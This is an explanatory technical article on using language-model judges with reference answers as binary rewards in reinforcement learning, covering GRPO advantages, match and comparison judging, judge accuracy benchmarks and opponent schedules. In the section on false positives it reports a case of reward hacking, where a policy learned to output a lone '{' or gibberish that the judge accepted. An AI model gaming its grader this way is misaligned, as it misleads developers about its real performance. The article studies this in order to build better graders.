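# Reference-answer judges as a binary reward for training language models

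## How a judge with a reference answer produces a reward

A reference-answer judge is a language model that grades another language model's outputs during training. For each output, it reads the task, the output and a reference answer that a person or a model wrote beforehand, then returns a verdict such as "same answer" or "different answer". Code converts the verdict into a number, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This number is the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Developers use these judges when an ordinary program can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, for instance when a medical or legal question takes a sentence or a paragraph to answer.

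### From rewards to a changed model

A prompt might ask, "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 17:10. How long is the journey?" The model in training, called the policy, answers this prompt several times. It picks each word at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. If a weak policy produces a group of eight rollouts and only two reach the correct answer of three hours, those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0.

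*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used algorithm for learning from such a group, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It gives every rollout an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below those of its siblings:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the example, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A passing rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a failing one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. GRPO assigns the rollout's advantage to each of its tokens (words or pieces of words), then adjusts the policy to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Two further terms keep the adjustment small. One removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set limit in a single update,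 and the other, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the model from before training. The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 rollouts per question rather than eight.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on how many rollouts in the group pass:

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none passed | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
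| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none failed |

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation inflates advantages when nearly all rollouts are right or nearly all are wrong. The inflation falls on the rarer outcome, so in the table a single pass among seven failures gets a far larger advantage than one of four passes. The division also makes the size of the reward irrelevant, so a reward of 10 for a pass instead of 1 would leave every figure in the table unchanged.

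The first and last rows are uniform groups, in which every rollout gets the same reward. The numerator is then zero for every rollout, so the policy learns nothing from the group. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that uniform groups are common even when the grading is correct, and that some versions of the algorithm filter them out.

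### Programs as graders, and where they stop working

For mathematics and code, the usual grader is a program. It takes little compute, gives the same result every time and needs no human labels. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a page in the documentation for its NeMo Gym reinforcement learning software, breaks answer checking into steps: extract the final answer from the output, bring it and the reference into comparable form, apply a rule of equality, and map the result to a reward. The rule can require an exact match, which suits multiple-choice letters. It can also ignore capitals and punctuation, allow a small numerical error, or use algebra software to match equivalent expressions such as x(x + 1) and x² + x.

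Every such rule covers only the variations its programmer foresaw. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two that checkers tend to miss: 0.5π versus 90° in a geometry problem, and "3 hours" versus "180 minutes". A policy that answered "180 minutes" to the train question could get a 0 for a correct answer. NVIDIA's *LLM-as-a-judge for math evaluation* adds multiple-choice questions, which can be answered with either the letter or the expression it stands for.

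Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers on the outputs of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and only 78% on a harder set of problems. The acceptance rate also depends on a checker's settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference.

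Adding rules helps up to a point, but each rule that loosens the check may let wrong answers through. NVIDIA warns in particular against open-ended lists of synonyms, which can make answers with different meanings count as equal.

The approach fails on free text because there is no short final answer to extract. Suppose the prompt asks why ice floats, and the reference reads "Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water." One rollout correctly says "A kilogram of ice fills more space than a kilogram of the liquid". Another incorrectly says "Water shrinks as it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water". If a program scores each rollout by dividing the number of distinct words it shares with the reference by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined, the correct rollout gets 0.16 and the incorrect one gets 0.85.

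Free text of this kind is common. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of real mathematics exam questions, and 45.4% of exam questions from many subjects, had a single numerical term as their answer. Reference answers in their school mathematics data averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with about one word in the standard benchmarks. When they used the word-overlap score as a reward, the trained policy reached 41.7% on the mathematics test, slightly below the untrained model's 43.4%. A cruder rule, which gave a reward of 1 if the reference appeared verbatim in the output, did much better at 57.2%. String rules can therefore be of some use on such data, presumably because enough of the references were short for the rule to pick up some correct answers.

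### The judge inside the loop

A judge replaces the rule of equality with a call to a second language model. In NeMo Gym, as NVIDIA's tutorial on judges shows, the software passes each finished rollout to a function called `verify()`, which must return a reward. The function inserts the material to be judged into a prompt template and sends it to the judge. For tasks with a reference answer, NeMo Gym provides `equivalence_llm_judge`, in which the judge must decide whether two answers are equivalent and end its response with one of two fixed labels, A=B or A!=B. A parser, a few lines of string search, looks for these labels in the judge's text, and a final rule maps the label it finds to a numerical reward.

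Su and colleagues used a more compact version. They told the judge to output only 0 or 1 and showed it the question, the expert's reference and the last line of the rollout.

NeMo Gym's parser takes the first label in the judge's reply as the verdict, so it can misread a judge that writes out its reasoning before answering. If the judge writes, "This looks like A!=B at first, but 180 minutes is three hours, so A=B," its conclusion is correct, but the parser records a fail. NVIDIA advises requiring the judge to output only the label, setting its sampling temperature to zero so that its replies vary less, and stripping out the reasoning that some models write before their answer.

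Sometimes neither label appears, so the code needs a default reward. The tutorial's main worked example uses 0.5. That example has no reference answer; its judge decides whether the policy helped with a harmless request, such as how to kill a Linux process, or wrongly refused. Because GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group, this default can reward the policy for confusing the judge, especially on hard prompts. If one of the six failing rollouts in the train example got 0.5 because its verdict was unreadable, its advantage would be about +0.44, and training would make it more likely. If all seven other rollouts had failed, its advantage would be +2.65, the same as for a lone correct answer, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference between 0.5 and 1.

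A default of 0 avoids this but fails some good rollouts. Su and colleagues' formula in effect defaults to 0, since it gives a reward of 1 only if the judge outputs a 1. NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.judge*, the reference page for the code that handles judge errors, likewise uses "a legitimate wrong answer" to describe a reply that arrives but cannot be parsed.

The same page treats a judge call differently if it never completes because of a timeout or server error. Such a failure gives no information about the rollout, so the software records it separately, excludes it from the aggregate scores and allows a retry. The tutorial's example gives both cases the default of 0.5, but NVIDIA tells developers of new components to keep them separate.

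A judge also takes time and money on every rollout, and it may favour an answer because of its position in the template. `equivalence_llm_judge` can run a second pass with the two answers swapped to catch this. NVIDIA recommends using a program wherever one suffices. A program and a judge can also be combined, as in Huang and colleagues' hybrid, where the judge checks only the answers that the program rejected.

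### Same answer, or better answer

So far the judge has only checked whether the rollout gives the same answer as the reference, which is called match judging. It suits the train question because the reference is correct and so is any equivalent answer.

In comparison judging, the judge decides whether the rollout is better than, equal to or worse than the reference. This suits a request such as "explain to a ten-year-old why ice floats", for which the reference is one decent attempt among many possible ones. A match judge would pass nearly every rollout that mentions density, however muddled the explanation, so nearly all rollouts in the group would get the same reward. A comparison judge can separate the clear explanations from the muddled ones. Comparison judging adds little on the train question, because one correct "3 hours" is no better than another.

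When the reference is wrong, a match judge fails a rollout that gets the answer right, while a comparison judge can still prefer it.

Comparison verdicts can have more than two grades. In Microsoft's *Grader*, a tool for evaluating models rather than training them, the judge rates how much better one response is than the other, and the tool converts "equal" to 0.5, "slightly better" to 0.75 and "much better" to 1. To turn such a scale into a binary reward, a developer has to choose the lowest grade that counts as a pass, and in particular whether a tie with the reference is enough.

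### False positives, false negatives and reward hacking

A false negative is a rollout that the judge fails although it does the task, such as "180 minutes" marked wrong against "3 hours". A false positive is a rollout that the judge passes although it fails the task, as would happen if a judge went by the wording and passed "Water shrinks as it freezes". Both terms depend on how the task is defined. Gupta and Joshi observe that a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the developer wanted valid reasoning, but not if only the answer mattered. They also report that answer-matching programs make mostly false negatives, while judges make mostly false positives.

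A judge's false-positive rate is easy to misread because it is a share of the wrong rollouts only. Suppose a judge passes 10% of wrong rollouts and all correct ones. If half of the policy's rollouts are correct, about one in eleven passes goes to a wrong rollout. If one in a hundred is correct, the judge passes about ten wrong rollouts for every correct one.

On a hard prompt, false rejections and false acceptances affect GRPO training differently. If only one of eight rollouts is correct and the judge rejects it, all eight get the same reward and the policy only misses a chance to learn from the prompt. If all eight are wrong and the judge accepts one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the policy learns from it as if it were correct.

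Reward hacking occurs when training raises the measured reward while performance on the intended task stalls or falls. It happens when the policy finds a kind of output that reliably earns a pass and that it can produce again, which the algorithm then reinforces. Scattered false positives are not enough. In one run by Huang and colleagues, which used a small judge fine-tuned for the purpose, the policy began answering maths problems with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, and the judge accepted them. The reward curve showed a sudden improvement after about 450 training steps. The researchers could tell that the improvement was spurious because they also had GPT-4o, a stronger model, grade samples from each stage of training. By GPT-4o's grading, the share of correct answers fell steeply towards the end.

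## Judging whether an answer matches the reference

A match judge compares only the final answers. It takes the reference as correct and does not solve the problem itself. If the reference for the train question wrongly read "4 hours", a judge following these rules would pass "240 minutes" and fail "3 hours".

### The judge's instructions

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark for testing judges and a typical prompt for match judging. The prompt contains the problem, the reference, the rollout and four numbered instructions.

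The first instruction limits the judge to the final result. The judge must ignore errors in the working and must not check independently whether the answer is correct. If it did check, it could solve the problem wrongly and overrule a correct reference.

Under the second, the answers need only be "essentially the same", and the judge should ignore irrelevant details such as units, symbols, rounding and the form of the expression. Mathematically equivalent answers count as a match. This wording requires the judge to use a lot of discretion, because taken literally it would let "3 minutes" match "3 hours", which differ only in their units.

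The third instruction requires the analysis to be in English. The fourth requires the judge to compare the answers in writing and then end with a separate line, "Final Judgment: Yes" or "Final Judgment: No", which a parser can separate from the analysis.

Su and colleagues wrote a stricter prompt. It requires the answers to "match exactly" and tells the judge to reject anything unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, though it allows the reference to be in a different language from the rollout. The prompt doesn't define an exact match, so the judge still has to decide whether x(x + 1) matches x² + x.

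### How accurate match judges are

To build VerifyBench, Yan and colleagues took questions with reference answers from 41 sources in mathematics, logic and general reasoning. They sorted the questions by type of answer (numbers, expressions, multiple-choice selections and strings of text) and left out proofs and open-ended questions. Twenty-two models answered 8,000 of the questions. At least two people labelled each selected answer, and another person settled disagreements. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

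VerifyBench-Hard, a companion set, contains 1,000 answers that are difficult to judge. Five strong models judged a large pool of answers, and people then labeled a sample of those that split the models three to two. Only 291 of the 1,000 are correct, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right 70.9% of the time.

In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) tested a newer judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, on both sets. They also looked for recurring mistakes in 5,000 separate examples and wrote small programs to prevent them. Each program decides the cases it covers and leaves the rest to the judge. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

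| Grader | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always answering "no" | 50.0 | 70.9 |
| Math-Verify, a program | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| CompassVerifier-32B, a specialized judge | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 96.3 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with Zhao and colleagues' prompt and programs | 96.8 | 92.4 |

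On the hard set, GPT-4o scored barely higher than a judge that rejects every answer would, and lower than a program that it easily outscored on ordinary items. Llama-3.2-3B's 33.9% is close to the 29.1% that a judge would get by accepting every answer. The researchers used Qwen3-32B as one of five models to select the hard items, which partly explains its low score on them.

On the ordinary set, errors were concentrated in a few kinds of answer. GPT-4o was right on 96.9% of integers, but on only 87.1% of answers with several unordered numbers and 78.1% of equations. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected the right numbers because they were in a different order. Judges also rejected unsimplified expressions without working out that they were equivalent to the reference.

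These differences also affect training. Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with five different graders. Judges that scored well on VerifyBench produced larger gains, and weak judges could make the policy worse.

### Training a smaller judge

Su and colleagues wanted a judge that was cheap to run and needed no human labels. They first checked whether two different models would return the same verdicts when an expert had written the reference. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, and GPT-4o graded the same answers, and the researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

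κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was above 0.86 on school mathematics and above 0.88 on college exam questions from many subjects. If each model passed 40% of the answers, they would agree on 52% by chance, and a kappa of 0.86 would mean they agreed on about 93%. That is high, but both models could be wrong about the same answers, and this comparison had no human labels to check them against.

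Given this agreement, a large judge could plausibly label the training data for a small one. Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 40,000 prompts, with four rollouts per prompt and Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. They kept all 160,000 rollouts with their verdicts and fine-tuned another 7-billion-parameter model to predict the verdicts. Because the policy changed during data collection, the rollouts varied in quality and formatting, which they expected to make the small judge more robust.

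They then used the small judge to train new policies on other prompts. For comparison, they trained policies with the rule that rewards any output containing the reference verbatim. In one set of runs with 30,000 prompts, policies trained with the small judge scored 63.0% on mathematics and 28.1% on the multi-subject questions, compared with 58.5% and 26.3% for those trained with the rule. Policies trained with the large judge scored 61.6% and 28.4%, so the small judge worked about as well as the large one.

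The small judge's advantage was much larger at the end of a longer run:

| Training prompts | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, small judge | Multi-subject, rule | Multi-subject, small judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| 60,000 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 100,000 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

The rule nearly caught up on mathematics before its results collapsed, and on the multi-subject questions it got steadily worse. Su and colleagues do not explain the decline. The small judge beat the rule by about ten percentage points on two datasets that were not used to train the judge.

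These accuracy figures may be inflated, however, because Qwen2.5-72B did the final grading and the small judge had learned to imitate its verdicts. If the two judges share mistakes, a policy could exploit them in training and still get a good final score. The gains over the rule are large, so this probably doesn't explain all of them, but an independent grader would have given a more reliable estimate.

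### Hard cases

For many rollouts, it is unclear whether the answer matches the reference. The table shows how a judge would grade them under a strict and a lenient instruction, and what each verdict would reward.

| Reference and rollout | Strict instruction | Lenient instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalent form: "x² + x", answered "x(x + 1)" | Fail; rewards writing the answer in a set form | Pass; rewards finding the right expression |
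| Rounded number: "1 + π", answered "4.14" | Fail; rewards exact calculation | Pass; rewards a usable estimate |
| False addition: "Canberra", answered "Canberra, Australia's largest city" | Fail; rewards answers that are true throughout | Pass; rewards naming the capital |
| Several answers: "Canberra", answered "Canberra or Sydney" | Fail; rewards committing to one answer | Pass; rewards listing likely candidates |
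| Refusal: "Canberra", answered "I don't know" | Fail; rewards guessing | Pass; rewards giving up |
| Wrong reasoning: "3 hours", reached by two errors that cancel out | Fail; rewards sound working | Pass; rewards the result |
| Wrong reference: "Sydney", answered "Canberra" | Fail; rewards repeating the mistake | Pass, if the judge may use its own knowledge; rewards what the judge believes |

People, like judges, can fail to recognize equivalent forms of an answer. In one VerifyBench item, the reference gives the minimum eccentricity of a hyperbola as (1 + √5)/2, and the rollout gives √((3 + √5)/2). Squaring both shows that they are equal. A judge recognized this and passed the rollout, but the human label is "false", so Yan and colleagues list the verdict among the judge's errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to test graders without human labels. The tester rewrites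 a correct answer without changing its meaning, so any rejection must be a false negative. Changing the meaning instead exposes false positives.

Whether a rounded number matches the reference depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which do not match if the problem asks for an exact value but can match in an applied problem that expects a rounded π. VerifyBench's general instruction to ignore rounding removes this distinction. Whether a minus sign matters can also depend on the question. One VerifyBench question asks for the difference between five picked apples and six apples still on the tree. The reference is 1 and the rollout's answer is −1. A judge marked −1 wrong, but the annotators marked it correct, presumably because they took the question to ask only for the size of the difference.

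Developers can write rules for false additions and multiple answers into the judge's prompt. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses separate judge prompts for questions with one correct answer, questions with several, and ambiguous questions. For a question with one answer, the main answer must be correct and nothing in the response may contradict it. Under this rule, "Canberra or Sydney" would fail, but a response with the false claim about Canberra's size could still pass. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of the single-answer responses, 99.3% of the multiple-answer responses and all of the ambiguous ones. The annotator checked only 50 responses per model for each type of question, so the sample may have included few awkward cases.

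The judge also needs a rule for incomplete lists. "Phobos" is a full answer to "Name a moon of Mars" but only half an answer to "Name the moons of Mars", even if the reference for both is "Phobos and Deimos". One item in VerifyBench-Hard asks for 19 words in alphabetical order. The rollout put its words in the right order but left out "cortex" and "foot". The annotators marked it wrong, so a binary reward based on their label would give it the same score as a rollout that sorted nothing.

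Neither passing nor failing refusals trains the policy to refuse only when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are "I don't know" and the other is a correct guess. If the judge fails refusals, GRPO gives the guess an advantage of +2.65 and each refusal −0.38. A wrong guess would have received the same reward of 0 as a refusal, so guessing never earns less than refusing. If the judge passes refusals, the policy can get the full reward on every prompt by refusing.

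Hedged answers lie between a refusal and a guess. Some VerifyBench puzzles ask for an animal's colour, which the policy must infer from other animals of the same species. In one puzzle, the reference was "white", and the annotators failed the answer that Julius's colour was impossible to determine. In another, the reference was "yellow", and they passed the answer that Lily was possibly yellow but that the context did not state this. A judge had failed that second answer. A policy trained on the annotators' verdicts could learn to mention the most likely answer without committing to it.

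VerifyBench's prompt has the judge grade only the final answer, whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound. One question asks how many positive and negative integers 12 is a multiple of. The rollout correctly found six positive and six negative integers but gave 6 as its final answer instead of 12, so the annotators failed it. To reward sound reasoning, a developer would need a judge that reads the whole response. Su and colleagues' judge is given only the last line.

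### When the reference is wrong

Benchmarks contain wrong references, as training data does. One VerifyBench-Hard item asks for the second derivative of cos x − sin x at π/6. The rollout's answer, (1 − √3)/2, is correct, but the human label is "false", presumably because the reference contains an error. An incomplete reference can also cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. If the reference for "Name a moon of Mars" is only "Phobos", a judge that relies on it alone will reject "Deimos".

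Judges do not always follow a wrong reference, even when their instructions require it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and had thirteen judges grade answers against them. Half the answers agreed with the reference in the prompt, so a judge that passed or failed everything would score 50%. In one test on science questions, they swapped each reference for another of the same general type. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

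Across the judges, accuracy fell most on answers that matched the wrong reference, because the judges often rejected them. When the replacement reference was a judge's own mistaken answer, that judge's accuracy hardly changed. The judges could therefore follow the instruction, but tended not to when the reference contradicted their own answer. Detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem.

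These two behaviours would harm training in different ways. A judge like GPT-4o would often fail both the true answer, because it contradicts the reference, and the answer that matches the reference, because it is false. Every answer in the group would then get the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from the group. GPT-5 would usually follow the reference, so it would reward the false answer and the policy would learn it.

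It is unclear whether stronger models will generally behave like GPT-5. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that this bias may grow as models improve, but it bases this on GPT-5.2's results in a broader test of conflicting knowledge. Its direct check of judging used GPT-4o.

### What the reference adds

Yan and colleagues measured how much a reference helps by removing it from the prompt, so the judge had to decide on its own whether the answer was correct. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on VerifyBench fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. Eleven of the twelve judges they tested this way lost about 6 to 19 percentage points. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, which was already below 50% with the reference.

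Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *ExpRL*, also tested what happens when the reference belongs to another problem. They kept the rollouts fixed and gave the judge the correct reference solution, no reference, or the solution to a different problem. Their judge does more than compare final answers. It reads the whole of the working and rates, from 1 to 5, how likely the reasoning is to lead to the reference solution. For this test, the researchers counted a score of 4 or 5 as a pass and calculated a misplacement rate:

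misplacement rate = (false-positive rate + false-negative rate) / 2

A judge that passed 20% of the incorrect rollouts and failed 10% of the correct ones would have a rate of 15%. Always giving the same verdict, or tossing a coin, would produce a rate of 50%, however many of the rollouts were correct. Lower is better:

| Judge and task | Correct reference | No reference | Wrong reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
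| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 48.6 | 48.5 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 17.8 | 39.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 18.8 | 36.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 18.2 | 38.5 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, open-ended science | 11.4 | 25.2 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 9.7 | 8.2 | 10.0 |

On mathematics, a correct reference roughly halved the misplacement rate for the three larger judges, while increasing model size from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters made almost no difference. With a wrong reference, these judges performed at about chance. The smallest judge was close to chance in every condition, so a reference helps little if the model can't compare an answer with it.

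VerifyBench has equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so a judge's misplacement rate on it is 100 minus its accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, the rate is 8.0 with the reference and 25.6 without it. The rates Xiang and colleagues report for mathematics are higher in both conditions, perhaps because their judge rated whole solutions to difficult problems instead of comparing final answers.

On coding, by contrast, the judge did about equally well in all three conditions. Two correct programs can look very different, so resemblance to the reference is weak evidence that a program works. Xiang and colleagues think the judge mostly traced the code using the problem statement and its example inputs and outputs, which it had in every condition. They tested only the 4-billion-parameter judge on coding, so it is unclear whether other judges would do the same.

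Even with this low error rate, the judge was a poor substitute for running the code. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter policy solved 36.5% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Training raised this to 41.9% when Xiang and colleagues used the judge's scores as the reward, and to 55.0% when the reward came from running the programs.

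## Judging whether an answer is better than the reference

A match judge treats the reference as correct. A comparison judge decides whether the rollout is better than the reference, so the quality of the reference determines how hard the task is. The same explanation of why ice floats might beat a reference written by a small model and lose to one written by an experienced science teacher.

If the opponent is much too strong or much too weak, most groups are uniform. Suppose the judge returns only wins and losses, and each rollout wins with probability p. All eight rollouts in a group then get the same reward with probability

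p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

If each of eight sampled answers independently has probability p of beating the reference, the chance that all eight get the same reward is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is 85% if the policy wins one comparison in fifty, under 1% if it wins half, and 66% if it wins nineteen in twenty. The same formula applies to a judge that checks whether answers match the reference, but there p depends on how hard the question is for the policy. In comparison judging, a developer can change p by picking another reference.

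### From verdicts to rewards

In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write long texts, from fiction to business and legal documents. Their judge gave each rollout 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, used a similar scale for open-ended prompts when it trained a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters. Its rewards were 1, 0 and −1 (*MiniMax-M1*, 2025). Doubling Lei and colleagues' reward and subtracting 1 gives the same values, so both scales produce the same advantages under GRPO. The scale matters when a developer adds another reward to it, as MiniMax did for prompts with explicit constraints, where a program also checked whether the rollout met them.

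MiniMax used comparison judging only for prompts without a correct answer. It used match judging for science and factual questions whose answers were known but too varied in form for a program to check. For these questions, the judge graded the rollout's consistency with the known answer on a five-grade scale rather than as a pass or a fail.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, required the judge to name either the rollout or the reference as better, so the reward was binary and needed no rule for ties. But a judge that finds two answers equally good must still choose one, and a slight bias toward longer answers, for example, can then decide the reward.

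Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a comparison as one term in a larger reward. They wanted to reduce false statements in long answers. An automatic fact-checker split each rollout into claims and searched the web for evidence. The reward was

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

where T is the number of claims and F the number that the evidence supports. The first term measures precision and the second the amount of correct detail. W is 1 if the judge prefers the rollout to the starting model's own answer, and 0 otherwise, including for a tie. An output in the wrong format got −1.

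| Design | Win | Tie | Loss | Opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lei and colleagues | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Answers by five models, from weakest to strongest |
| *MiniMax-M1* | 1 | 0 | −1 | One selected answer per prompt |
| Chen and colleagues | μ | 0 | 0 | The starting model's answer |
| Huang, Cheng and colleagues | 1 | no such verdict | 0 | GPT-4o's answer |

Chen and colleagues added W because a policy can score well on the other two terms without answering the question. When they asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. They set μ to 0.1 in the runs that used the comparison, so a win adds 0.1 to the reward. For a rollout with 30 supported claims out of 40, the precision term is 30/41, or 0.73, and a win adds as much as getting about four more of the 40 claims right.

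An 8-billion-parameter policy was trained with several versions of the reward, and the results were averaged over six sets of factual questions. GPT-4o judged whether the trained policy's answers were more helpful than the starting model's, so a win rate of 50% means no change.

| Terms in the reward | Supported claims (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model, no training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
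| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision, comparison | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01), comparison | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.1), comparison | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Adding the comparison to the precision term raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by 1.6 points. But when the detail term had a large weight (λ = 0.1), the win rate fell below 50% again. At that weight, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward (taking the logarithm as natural), which is most of what a win adds.

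The judge in these runs was the starting model. In response to a single prompt, it wrote its own answer to the question and then compared that answer with the rollout. This removes the separate step of generating references, but it means the judge and the opponent have to be the same model. Language models are also known to favor their own writing, which would make W harder to get, though for every rollout in the group. The gain in win rate with this small judge also appeared when GPT-4o was the judge.

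### Choosing the opponent

Lei and colleagues tested how the strength of the reference affects training. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against different sets of references, each fixed throughout the run, and scored the resulting models on WritingBench, a benchmark of over 1,200 writing tasks. Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 83.7. It reached 86.8 with its own earlier answers as references, 87.0 with answers by the stronger model Qwen-Plus, and 86.2 with answers by DeepSeek-R1. When the reference for each prompt was the best answer available from any model, it scored 82.5, lower than before reinforcement learning.

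The researchers argue that wins against the best answers were too rare early on, which destabilized training, and that weak references hold a policy back because it soon wins nearly every comparison. Their figures support the second claim less well. The policy's own answers did only 0.2 points worse than Qwen-Plus's, which is within the variation between repeated evaluations.

Their remedy is a schedule that gives each prompt its own sequence of opponents:

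1. Before training, the policy and four stronger models (Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1) answer every prompt.
2. A judge specialized in writing scores the five answers on several criteria. The gap between the best competitor's score and the policy's is the prompt's "learning potential". The researchers drop prompts on which every competitor scored badly and keep the 1,500 with the largest gaps from each of two datasets.
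3. They sort the answers to each prompt from weakest to strongest. The weakest, which is usually close to the policy's own level, becomes the first reference.
4. Whenever the prompt comes up in training, the policy writes a new answer and the judge compares it with the current reference.
5. After a win, the next stronger answer becomes the reference for that prompt. After a tie or a loss, the reference stays the same. Once the policy reaches the strongest answer, it keeps facing that one.

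A prompt moves to a stronger reference after a single win and never moves back, so one mistaken verdict can leave the policy with a reference that is too strong. The length of training limits the damage. A run had about 400 steps of 32 prompts each, so each of the 3,000 prompts came up roughly four times. Getting from the weakest of five references to the strongest takes four wins, so on most prompts the policy probably faced the strongest reference late or never. This may be part of why the schedule avoids the collapse seen with the best references.

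The main runs used PPO, an older relative of GRPO. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, so it doesn't need a group. The table gives the average score on three writing benchmarks. All three policies had already learned from a large set of writing examples.

| Policy | Before | After imitating the strong references | After reinforcement learning with the schedule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
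| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.2 | 82.0 | 84.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 84.1 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0 | not reported | 88.5 |

Training these policies to imitate the references barely improved them, while rewarding answers judged better than the references helped. On the smaller Qwen model, GRPO and PPO both averaged 84.5, and replacing the judge, Qwen-Plus, with DeepSeek-V3 gave 84.3.

Only part of the gain came from the schedule. The 7-billion-parameter policy reached 83.4 without a schedule and 83.8 with a fixed division of the prompts into two levels of difficulty. The full schedule scored 0.7 points higher than the fixed division, a difference not much larger than the reported standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.4.

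The benchmark judges were different models from the training judge, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned the training judge's preferences. But there was some overlap, because WritingBench's judge had also ranked the references. Lei and colleagues therefore had people compare answers to 100 of the prompts, and these annotators preferred the new policies to the best competing models trained by imitation.

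MiniMax kept one reference per prompt, chosen from candidate answers written by several models, its own and others'. After an internal quality check, the trained judge compared the candidates in a Swiss-round tournament to find the most suitable one. Each round of a Swiss tournament pairs candidates with similar scores, and none are eliminated. With eight candidates, three rounds take 12 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 28. Lei and colleagues' experiment suggests that the winner may not be the most suitable reference for a policy that is still weak.

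Huang, Cheng and colleagues kept a strong reference answer and helped the policy beat it. Their judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, also wrote a critique of each rollout without mentioning that a reference existed. The policy used its failed rollouts and their critiques to write revised answers. If all eight rollouts for a prompt had lost, the researchers replaced one with a revised answer that beat the reference, so that the rewards in the group were no longer all the same. They also trained the policy to revise answers.

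On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average over five chat and writing benchmarks rose from 38.8 with plain comparison rewards to 49.6 with this method. Sampling 16 rollouts instead of eight, which takes about as much computation as writing the revisions, gave an average of only 41.1. The gain depended on when revisions were added. When the researchers put the best revision into every group, whether or not the rollouts had failed, the average was 36.0, worse than with no revisions.

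### Several opponents at once

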